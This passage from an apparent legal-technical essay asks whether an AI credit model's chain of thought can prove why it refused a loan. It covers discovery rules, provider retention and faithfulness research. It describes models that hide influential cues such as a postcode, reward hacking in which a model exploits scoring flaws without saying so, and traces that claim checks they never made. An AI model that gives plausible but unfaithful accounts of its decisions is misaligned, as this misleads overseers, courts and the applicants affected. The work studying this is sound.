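The probability also equals the lower bound if the change of postcode could never turn a loan into a refusal. That assumption may be reasonable for some poisons, which never cure anyone, but it is doubtful for a language model, because any change to the prompt can lead the model to write something different. The applicant has the burden of proof, so she would do better to rely on the lower bound, which holds without that assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds, and it might help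 here to know that the chain of thought comes between the form and the answer.

An average over many people can be badly wrong about one of them. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over the death of a man who had chosen to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug to patients, 16 in 1,000 died with it and 14 in 1,000 died without it, which suggests the drug caused about one in eight deaths among its users.

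Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users of the drug died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. The two groups were the same size, so the non-users who died made up 14 in 1,000 of all the patients. The experiment predicts the same death rate if nobody takes the drug. Hence nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused every death among its users, including this man's. The numbers were contrived to make the point, but an average for all the lender's applicants could mislead in a similar way, so the applicant needs p and q for her own form.

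### A cause of the answer or a description of its causes

The postcode and the trading history come from the form. The chain of thought is text that the model wrote in response. A lawyer who says that this text "explains" the refusal could mean either of two things, and each can be true without the other. The lawyer could mean that the text was among the causes of the refusal, so that different text would have led to a loan, or that the text correctly describes what caused the refusal.

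Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to choose discouraging words. The model writes that fourteen months is a short trading history, each later sentence builds on that, and the text ends in a refusal. With a postcode from a wealthy district, the model describes the same fourteen months as "a promising start" and approves the loan. The text helped to cause the refusal, but it is a poor account of the causes because it leaves out the postcode.

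Suppose instead that the short trading history determines the refusal in the network's activations before the model writes anything. The model then writes several paragraphs about that history. If a tester replaced them with unrelated text, the model would still refuse. The paragraphs name the right cause of the refusal but did not help cause it. ChatGPT wrote its rationales in the humanities grants case after the "Yes", so even if they were accurate, they did not help cause that answer.

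Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other. Researchers can test whether a chain of thought has any influence on the answer by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose the lender's expert testifies that deleting the paragraph about trading history turns the refusal into a loan. The lender's lawyer may tell the jury that the trading history was therefore the reason and the postcode was not. But the deletion could have the same effect in the example where the postcode led the model to write the discouraging paragraph.

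*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) similarly argues that a model may correctly predict a person's choice and give a plausible rationale for it without identifying what produced it. Likewise, the agreement between the lender's trace and the refusal is weak evidence that the trace identifies what produced the refusal, because a model that writes plausible reasons for whatever answer it is going to give would also produce a trace that agrees.

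### Through the trace or around it

The postcode can affect the answer by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought. It can also affect the answer directly, because the form is still in the sequence when the model answers. A tester can separate the two routes by combining a form with a chain of thought the model wrote for a different form.

R(a, b) is the refusal rate when the form has postcode a and the chain of thought comes from a run with postcode b. Her postcode is h, and the other one is o.

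| Effect of the postcode | Definition | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | R(h, h) − R(o, o) | The postcode, with a new chain of thought each time |
| Direct, bypassing the trace | R(h, h) − R(o, h) | Only the postcode on the form |
| Mediated, through the trace | R(o, h) − R(o, o) | Only the chain of thought |

The total effect is p − q, which on these definitions is the sum of the direct and mediated effects. A tester could also measure the mediated effect with the applicant's own postcode on the form. That can give a different split, since the same discouraging paragraph may hurt an application more with one postcode than with another. An expert should therefore say which version the figures use. To test the applicant's individual decision, the tester can also keep the exact chain of thought from her file and change only the form.

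The postcode's mediated effect can differ from the influence a reader can see in the text. In the "promising start" example, the whole effect could run through the chain of thought even though the text never mentions the postcode. The text could also list the postcode as a reason for refusal when the postcode affected the answer only directly.

The two effects can also cancel out. The postcode might push the answer directly towards refusal but also lead the model to write a more careful and favourable assessment. Halpern discusses a puzzle with this structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. With the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. Yet the assassin would not have added the poison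 without the antidote, and Halpern accepts that the result seems unreasonable.

For most discrimination claims, the total effect is the better guide. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch asked whether changing the employee's sex would have led the employer to a different choice. For the loan, that means changing the postcode and letting the model write a new chain of thought. A direct effect that the trace cancelled out would not meet that test, though a claimant might argue that it meets a looser standard such as "motivating factor".

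### The conditions

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, propose that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input was decisive or influential. They suggest asking, for example, what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A reasoning trace can count as a causal explanation in that sense if it meets these conditions:

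- It names factors that someone could change. "Fourteen months of trading" qualifies, but "overall risk profile" does not, because a tester wouldn't know which part of the form to alter.
- The factors it presents as decisive really were causes of this decision. In an ordinary civil case, that means changing them would more probably than not have led to a loan. Where two factors were each enough, the tester has to change both.
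- It leaves out no cause that matters to the dispute. Nobody expects an account of a forest fire to mention oxygen, and the trace needn't mention that the applicant completed every box on the form. It does have to mention the postcode if the postcode made a difference.
- Its accuracy is not a coincidence. If different factors had caused the refusal, the trace would have named those instead. Wang similarly asks for evidence that rules out a system that merely writes plausible reasons for a known or predicted choice.

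A trace can be a causal explanation of the refusal without being one of its causes. A lender that claims only that the short trading history led to the refusal needn't prove that the trace had any influence. It must also prove that influence if it claims that the model refused because of the reasoning in the trace.

The applicant's lawyer can tell from the chain of thought alone that it names a factor someone could change. To check the other conditions, she needs to know how the model would behave if the form were different, but the lender has run it on this application only once.

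## Which reasoning records exist and who keeps them

In the loan case, the lender handed over the model's full chain of thought. A lender that rents a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ordinarily couldn't do that, because these companies withhold the raw text and give customers a summary, an encrypted copy, or both. The lender must have used a developer that shares the raw text, perhaps one that hosts an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

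Three parties could hold records of the refusal: the provider, which supplies the model; the deployer (here the lender), which uses it to make decisions; and the applicant. The applicant may have only her copy of the form and the refusal letter.

### Text from the model, events from other software

Suppose the chain of thought includes the sentence "I checked the firm's credit record and found no missed payments." The model could have generated that sentence without requesting a credit record. The lender's program writes the action log, so if the log contains no request, the sentence is probably false. The credit agency should also have a record of any request, which could confirm whether one was made.

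The model writes some of the text in an action log, because it writes the tool calls and some tools include a field for a reason. If the agent files the refusal in the lender's database with the reason "short trading history", the log is good evidence of what the agent filed and when. But those words are no better evidence of why the model refused than the same words in the chain of thought. The log can also prove that the credit record reached the model, but not that the answer depended on it.

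Engineers decide in advance what a log will contain. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of debating exercises for lawyers from August 2026, includes a sample essay about these choices. A log may record the details of each tool call or only that it happened. It may cover every request or one in a hundred, and it may store the prompt or only a hash, a short code computed from the prompt. A one-in-a-hundred sample is fine for finding faults, but it will probably miss the applicant's case. The essay calls an agent's log the first draft of its operator's defence. The tutor in the exercise agrees that logs are designed but rejects the suggestion that engineers design them to protect the operator. That seems right, since engineers mostly make these choices to save money and find bugs.

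These are the main records:

| Record | What makes it | What it can show | What it leaves out | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model, before it answers | Text that could influence the answer | Influences that never became text | The provider, or whoever runs an open-weight model |
| Scratchpad in the visible output | The model, because the deployer's prompt asks for working | The working that the model wrote on request | Any hidden chain of thought that came first | The deployer |
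| Reasoning summary | The provider's software, often a second model | The main points of the chain of thought | Exact wording and minor points | The deployer, if it asked for one |
| Encrypted reasoning | The provider's software | Nothing, until the provider decrypts it | Influences that never became text | The deployer has the file and the provider has the key |
| After-the-fact explanation | The model, after it answers | What the model writes when somebody asks why | Whatever produced the answer | Whoever asked |
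| Tool calls and results | The model writes the call and other software returns the result | What the model requested and received, and when | Whether the result affected the answer | The deployer and the tool's operator |
| Retrieved documents | Search software | Which passages the model had in front of it | Passages that the search passed over | The deployer or its search supplier |
| Messages between agents | One model writes them and other software delivers them | What one agent told another | The first agent's own chain of thought | The deployer |
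| System prompt | People at the deployer | The standing instructions for every application | Whether the model followed them | The deployer |
| Model version and settings | The deployer's request and the provider's software | Which model ran, and how | Random numbers and server load | Both |
| The stored model | Training | How the model behaves on a new run | What happened on the original run | The provider, or anyone with open weights |

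### What customers receive in place of the chain of thought

OpenAI does not return raw reasoning through its API, the interface that connects a customer's software to the model. Customers can get a summary, but only if their software requests one. The response also reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. A lender that never requested summaries might therefore have a record that the model used 4,000 reasoning tokens on a loan refusal, but no readable record of the reasoning.

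According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the readable reasoning from its Claude models is a summary written by a different model from the one that handled the request. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the customer must turn on even the summary. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model might not treat an applicant's postcode as a key idea if the chain of thought mentions it only once, in passing. The absence of the postcode from a summary is therefore weaker evidence than its absence from the full text.

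A reader can also mistake other text for reasoning. Some recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for whoever is watching the agent work. The customer receives a shortened version of each update. If the customer has turned on summaries of the reasoning, nothing in the response distinguishes the updates from those summaries. A lawyer could then quote an update to a jury as the model's private reasoning, even though the model wrote it for people to read.

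Google's *Gemini thinking*, which predates Gemini 4, describes an optional summary and an encrypted "signature" for each step of reasoning. The signature is always present, but the summary can be missing if the customer didn't request it or the model did too little reasoning to summarise. An empty summary field in a lender's files could have either cause.

#### The encrypted copy

Providers return encrypted reasoning so that a model can continue where it left off. After a tool call, for example, the lender's software sends the result and the encrypted reasoning to the provider. The provider then decrypts the reasoning and puts it back in the model's input. Anthropic says its signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning when it isn't storing the response.

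Customers may have these files without knowing it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming tool had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character signature and no text where he expected the model's reasoning.

If the lender saves every response in full, its encrypted copy of the reasoning could outlast the provider's own records. The provider could then presumably decrypt the reasoning behind a two-year-old loan refusal, if it still had the key. OpenAI and Anthropic describe decryption as a way to continue a conversation, not as a service for litigants. Google calls its signature an encrypted representation of the model's "internal reasoning state", which might not be readable text even after decryption.

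Providers have commercial reasons to resist disclosing raw reasoning. OpenAI limits the reuse of encrypted reasoning partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another company's outputs. A provider would probably argue that raw reasoning is a trade secret, and a judge could respond by limiting who may see it.

None of this applies to a lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone who runs the company's open-weight models can access the raw chain of thought. OpenAI advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's instructions. This product-design advice would not excuse a lender from producing the text in discovery.

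#### Asking the model to write its reasons

A deployer can avoid the restrictions to some extent by telling the model to write its working in the answer. An ordinary model then produces a scratchpad that the deployer receives in full. A reasoning model, however, may already have reached its conclusion in a hidden chain of thought. The visible working would then appear before the word "refuse" in the answer, but the model would have written it after the reasoning that led to that decision. Anthropic also warns that several recent models may decline to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

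The lender's manager might instead ask the model afterward why it refused the loan. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but its older models do not. An older model would explain the refusal from the same form and letter that the manager can read. The same is true if the manager starts a new conversation or switches to a different family of models.

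### Records of what went into the model

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the deployer puts before every application. People usually write it, so it can be direct evidence of what the lender wanted. An instruction to avoid certain districts would help the applicant's case more than anything in the chain of thought. Lenders revise these instructions, so the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the refusal.

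Many agents also search a company's files and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. If the lender's agent retrieved a page of the lender's credit policy, a log with only the file name might be useless after someone edits the file. ComplexDiscovery offers for debate the proposition that retrieval is the first part of the record to disappear. In the sample essay, an agent retrieves 400 passages and discards 380. A log of the remaining 20 would show what the model read but not what the search software had found and rejected.

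When several agents share the work, each may receive only what the others send. One agent might assess the application and send "refuse, short trading history" to a second agent that writes the letter. The letter would repeat the message accurately, and the second agent's chain of thought would contain nothing about postcodes, because it never received the form. An investigator would need the first agent's records.

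The model name in a lender's records may not identify the exact version that refused the loan. OpenAI releases dated versions, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but customers can also request plain gpt-5.5, and OpenAI can change which dated version that name refers to. If the lender logged only the plain name, anyone who wants to run the application again might not be able to tell which version to use.

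The record of settings can be incomplete too. Anthropic no longer lets customers change the temperature on its recent models, so the lender has no temperature setting to record. The random numbers used in sampling stay with the provider, if anyone keeps them. Some OpenAI models let a customer change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but later responses still list the original level, so an expert who relied on the listed level would get the setting wrong.

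### How long providers keep their copies

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It also stores responses from its main API for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Some other records, such as saved conversations, are kept until the customer deletes them. Because a later request can refer to a stored response and make its reasoning available to the model again, OpenAI must store that reasoning in some form, even though the customer can't read it. OpenAI mentions prompts and responses in its description of the abuse logs but doesn't specify whether a response includes the hidden reasoning.

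Anthropic's statements about how long it keeps API data don't quite agree. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it does not keep conversation content by default, except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which require 30 days' retention. Anthropic may also keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, and it keeps transcripts from the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. The applicant's lawyer would have to ask what Anthropic actually held on the day.

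Google keeps prompts, added context and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. It also stores interactions for the customer's own use, which paying customers can keep for 7, 14, 28 or 55 days, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes separate logs that belong to the customer. Google turns these on by default for its newer API and, in projects created since 26 October 2026, for its older one. A lender could therefore have useful records at Google without having chosen to create them.

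A lender that handles sensitive financial data may prefer that its AI provider not keep records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers "zero data retention", under which the provider generally does not store prompts and responses after it has answered. This protects applicants' privacy, but the lender's copy may then be the only one. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system to detect misuse without retaining customers' data, while Anthropic had begun to require 30 days' retention from businesses that use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

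If the lender rents the model through a cloud service, the cloud provider may also keep records. Google keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the customers must agree to share them with Anthropic. Companies that run outside tools may keep data too. OpenAI warns that data sent to another company's tool server is subject to that company's retention policy.

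All these periods are short compared with the time a person has to sue. An applicant has five years to bring a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the provider may delete its copy before she finds a lawyer.

### When the lender must preserve records

In United States civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence arises when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. A lender need not expect every refused applicant to sue, but if an applicant's lawyer writes to allege discrimination, the lender has to stop any automatic deletion of relevant records. The law firm Katten's guide *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) advises companies to include AI prompts, outputs and account settings when they tell staff what to keep.

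Lenders must also keep some records whether or not there is a lawsuit. For a small business like the applicant's, Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep the application, and other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for twelve months after it announces its decision. The better argument seems to be that this information includes the chain of thought, because the model generated its answer from a sequence that included that text. A lender might argue that the chain of thought was a product of the evaluation and not something it used. A lender that received only a refusal, with no reasoning, would have no chain of thought to keep.

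#### Possession, custody or control

Rule 34 covers electronic records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". According to Katten, this includes data on another company's servers that the party can access, so a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it. Federal courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to obtain the records or only the practical ability to get them.

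By either standard, the lender controls its prompts, the model's answers, any summaries it received and its own action log. It probably does not control a raw chain of thought that the provider refuses to release. If the lender's software saved the encrypted copy, the lender possesses it and should preserve it once it expects a lawsuit, even though nobody there can read it.

The duty to preserve applies only to records that exist, so a lender that left summaries off has not destroyed evidence. The applicant can still point out that the lender chose to have no readable account of decisions about people's livelihoods, but that is an argument about how carefully the lender behaved.

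#### What happens when records are lost

Rule 37(e) governs electronic records that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps. It applies only if the party cannot restore or replace them from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

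Running a loan application through the model again, even many times, would not recover the chain of thought that preceded the original refusal. If its exact words matter to the claim, a lender that deleted it cannot replace it by offering re-runs.

The applicant would also have trouble proving intent if the provider had deleted its copy under an ordinary 30-day schedule before anyone complained. The lender would have had no duty yet to preserve the record for litigation, so Rule 37(e) would not apply. Her position would be much stronger if the lender had received her lawyer's letter on day ten and still let the scheduled deletion go ahead.

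### Getting records from the provider

The provider is not a party to the applicant's lawsuit, so she cannot use Rule 34 to request records from it directly. She can instead subpoena them under Rule 45, which applies to people and companies outside the lawsuit. The provider can object, and a judge must limit a subpoena that imposes an undue burden and may limit one that demands trade secrets. The provider also generally has no duty to preserve records for the lawsuit before a subpoena arrives, so they may no longer exist if the applicant waits too long.

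The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, may be another obstacle. It restricts when companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public can disclose their contents, and it has no general exception for civil subpoenas. Courts have not settled how it applies to companies that supply language models. The Act does allow disclosure with the customer's consent. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court treated text messages held by the city's service provider as within the city's control, because the city could consent to their release. A judge could similarly order the lender to ask the model's provider for the records.

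This works best for the lender's prompts and the model's answers, which are the lender's own data. The lender's consent might not release a chain of thought that the provider never agreed to show the lender. If the lender kept the encrypted copy, the applicant could ask the court to order the lender to produce the file and the provider to decrypt it. The provider could decrypt the file for a single application without searching its archives, which would weaken an objection based on burden but not one based on trade secrets.

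### What courts have ordered

#### The OpenAI copyright litigation

The best-known preservation order about AI records comes from *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, in which newspapers and authors are suing the company over its use of their work. Katten reports that on 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, but the district judge upheld the order.

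ComplexDiscovery reports that the parties negotiated a narrower arrangement to replace the order. OpenAI's general obligation to save newly deleted conversations ended in September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In a separate ruling that year, the court found that some chat logs OpenAI had inadvertently lost were not relevant to the issues, so Rule 37(e) did not apply.

For the loan applicant, the case establishes that a court order can override a provider's deletion schedule. OpenAI exempts data it is legally required to keep from its usual retention periods. But OpenAI was a defendant, and a judge would be less likely to impose such a broad duty on a company that wasn't being sued. The logs were also evidence of what ChatGPT had written and for whom, and the quoted phrase "output log data" leaves unclear whether hidden reasoning counts as output.

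#### An expert's prompts

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group's expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used a program based on ChatGPT to narrow down a large set of Shell's documents. A magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the group to produce her prompts and queries, reasoning that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that selecting the documents was part of hers (quoted in Scarinci Hollenbeck, *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery*, 2 December 2026). The group objected, and as of that article the order was on hold pending review by the district judge.

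The order's reasoning would help the loan applicant somewhat. If the way an expert used a model to select documents is part of her method, the way a lender used one to select borrowers is even more clearly relevant to a claim about that selection. But the order covers what a person typed into the program and does not require anyone to produce the model's reasoning.

An expert can also hand over such records without a court order. In a Texas case over a fatal factory explosion, lawyers discovered during a deposition (pre-trial questioning under oath) that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT extensively. He then handed over about 350 pages of chat history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 30% of the fault to 3M. The damaging text was again typed by a person, which makes it much easier to interpret than a model's account of its own reasons.

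Prompts that lawyers write have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California held that the plaintiffs' test prompts were protected as attorney work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case, but that the plaintiffs had lost this protection for prompts and outputs they relied on in their complaint. The applicant's lawyer could therefore run the loan form privately, but if she put favourable results in her complaint, she would probably have to disclose the prompts behind them.

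#### Hidden reasoning

None of these orders required a company to produce a model's hidden chain of thought, and no such order is widely known. One could exist, because many discovery orders are never published or reported. According to ComplexDiscovery, as of August 2026 no order had squarely tested how to authenticate even the more ordinary logs of AI agents, meaning how to prove that a log is what it appears to be.

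### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

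Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation, but it does not expressly require anyone to log reasoning text. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. It has no such list for credit assessments. A regulator could argue that a chain of thought helps to identify risks, but a lender could probably make a reasonable case that a log of inputs, outputs, times and model versions is enough.

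The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which raises the same problem as Rule 34. A lender that builds its own credit agent on a model rented from another company may count as the provider of the high-risk system. It would then have the duties of both provider and deployer but might never receive the model's raw reasoning.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU's July 2026 postponement covers them too. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit assessments of individuals, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products. Until then, claimants have to use other laws to obtain the records, such as national disclosure rules and, for defective products, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

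The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Its final draft ballot, normally the last vote before publication, began on 28 August 2026. A published ISO standard is not binding by itself, and following this one would not automatically satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act. If European standards bodies adopted it and the European Commission officially cited it, companies that followed it could claim a legal presumption that they had complied with the parts of the Act it covers.

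## Whether a trace reports the factors that mattered

The lender argues that because the chain of thought never mentions the postcode, the postcode played no part in the refusal. This argument works only if the chain of thought usually includes the factors that affect the model's answers. Researchers have tested this since about 2023, mostly by adding a factor so that they know it mattered.

### Faithful, plausible, complete and correct

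A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports the factors that produced the output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. The paragraphs about a short trading history would convince many loan officers, and would do so just as well if the model had refused the loan because of the postcode. A trace can also be faithful but hard to believe, for example if the model refused the loan because the firm's name resembled that of a notorious bankrupt, and the trace reported this.

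A complete trace includes every factor that mattered. If the trading history and the postcode both made a difference, a trace that cites only the trading history is accurate but incomplete. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a trace unfaithful, and that disagreement affects how they interpret most of the experiments.

Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question from whether the decision is correct. The model might misread a turnover of €90,000 as €9,000, write down the wrong figure and refuse the loan because of it. The trace would then faithfully report why the model made a bad decision. Or the lender's criteria might rule out every firm under two years old. Refusing such a firm would be correct even if the model did so because of the postcode and the trace was unfaithful.

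Current models easily produce plausible text. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and had another model sort more than 600 answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. About 86% of the answers fell into the two most principled stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, argued from high principles but chose an action more typical of a lower stage. This finding depends on a model's judgement of which actions fit which stage, but it suggests that a model can give a polished justification that doesn't match the choice it makes in the same answer.

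### Planting a cue

Nobody knows in advance what caused a model's answer, so the standard experiment adds a cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice exam questions:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random and ask again, with a cue that points to it. One cue is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is that option.
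3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The third step applies the but-for test by changing only the cue. Young compared single runs, so random variation could account for some of the changed answers. To limit this, he set the temperature to zero and counted only switches to one particular wrong option. Researchers usually call the share of traces that acknowledge the cue the faithfulness rate, but "mention rate" is more accurate because the test doesn't check anything else in the trace.

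Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the right option always had the same letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Turpin's team also tested social stereotypes by giving models ambiguous stories about two people from different groups, with weak evidence against one of them, and then swapping the evidence to the other person. Models sometimes blamed the same person both times and explained the evidence away when it didn't fit the stereotype. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are obsolete and were not reasoning models, but the stereotype test is the closest of all these experiments to a discrimination claim.

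Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Young found no consistent relationship between length and mention rates across the 12 models he tested. Length therefore gives a juror no good reason to trust a trace.

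Chen's team also examined reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Young reports that training made the models use the cues more, but that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A developer who rewards a model for its final answers can therefore accidentally teach it to rely on a factor without teaching it to write that factor down.

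### One model, two very different rates

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, but DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, so anyone who downloaded it can still run it. Young retested R1 and found that it acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, almost twice Chen's figure. He suggests three possible reasons for the difference. His cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and he defined acknowledgement more broadly.

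Across all 12 models, the average was 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do reliably better. The results also depended on the cue and on who counted:

| Cue | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
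| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor cue. A keyword search counts any chain of thought that contains a phrase such as "professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A chain of thought that mentions the professor, works through the problem and reaches the professor's answer could pass the keyword search and fail Claude's check. Lawyers would likewise disagree over whether mentioning a factor is enough if a trace listed the postcode among the form's contents and never referred to it again.

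Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords related to the cue. These appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a refusal letter based on the final answer is unlikely to mention the postcode, even if the chain of thought does.

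### Information that the model has to infer

A postcode on a loan application is an ordinary detail, unlike a note that a professor recommends refusal, which an application wouldn't contain. The model would have to infer what the postcode suggests about residents' income or ethnicity. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this kind of information in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

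The researchers asked models questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave each model information about the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as e-mails or browsing history, from which the model had to work out the preference. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers then counted how many of the answers that matched the user's preference had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

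All 15 models recorded that decision less often when they had to infer the preference, or when it came from a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on only seven models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points, so a lender can't assume that a similar instruction would make its traces complete.

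These results concern models that businesses can run today, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. However, each question had two sides, and only about half the answers matched the user's preference, so some matches could be coincidences. In those cases, the chain of thought correctly left the preference out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the information, but they could not eliminate it. Coincidental matches might explain part of the gap if information from tools influenced the answers less.

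### Omissions that nobody planted

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding cues. They asked pairs of questions where the right answer to one is yes and to the other is no, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. They collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did far worse on one question than on the other and the errors fitted a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

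In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the chain of thought printed in the paper compares the two places' hemispheres. When the question was reversed, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The chain of thought printed for that question relies on the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each chain of thought looks reasonable alone, and a court would normally see only one of them.

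The rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. This is consistent with Chen's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted most cues. Chen's rate covers only cases in which a cue had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many in which the model had no bias to report. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous, so the very low rates may not measure unfaithfulness at all.

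A different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts. That could explain many of the pairs, since in about half of them the model changed the facts it cited but not its argument. It can't explain the roughly 18% in which the model cited the same facts and argued differently. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the questions had factual answers that the researchers could check. A judgment about whether a firm can repay is harder to check, because a model can defend either a loan or a refusal without writing anything false.

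The same team found traces that describe work they don't contain. On a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all the others. Its final answer was correct. The team compared three pairs of models on such problems, and in each pair the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary one.

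A trace can also mislead by omission alone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by experiment without planting hints, describes chains of thought that omit important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

### Explanations that follow a label

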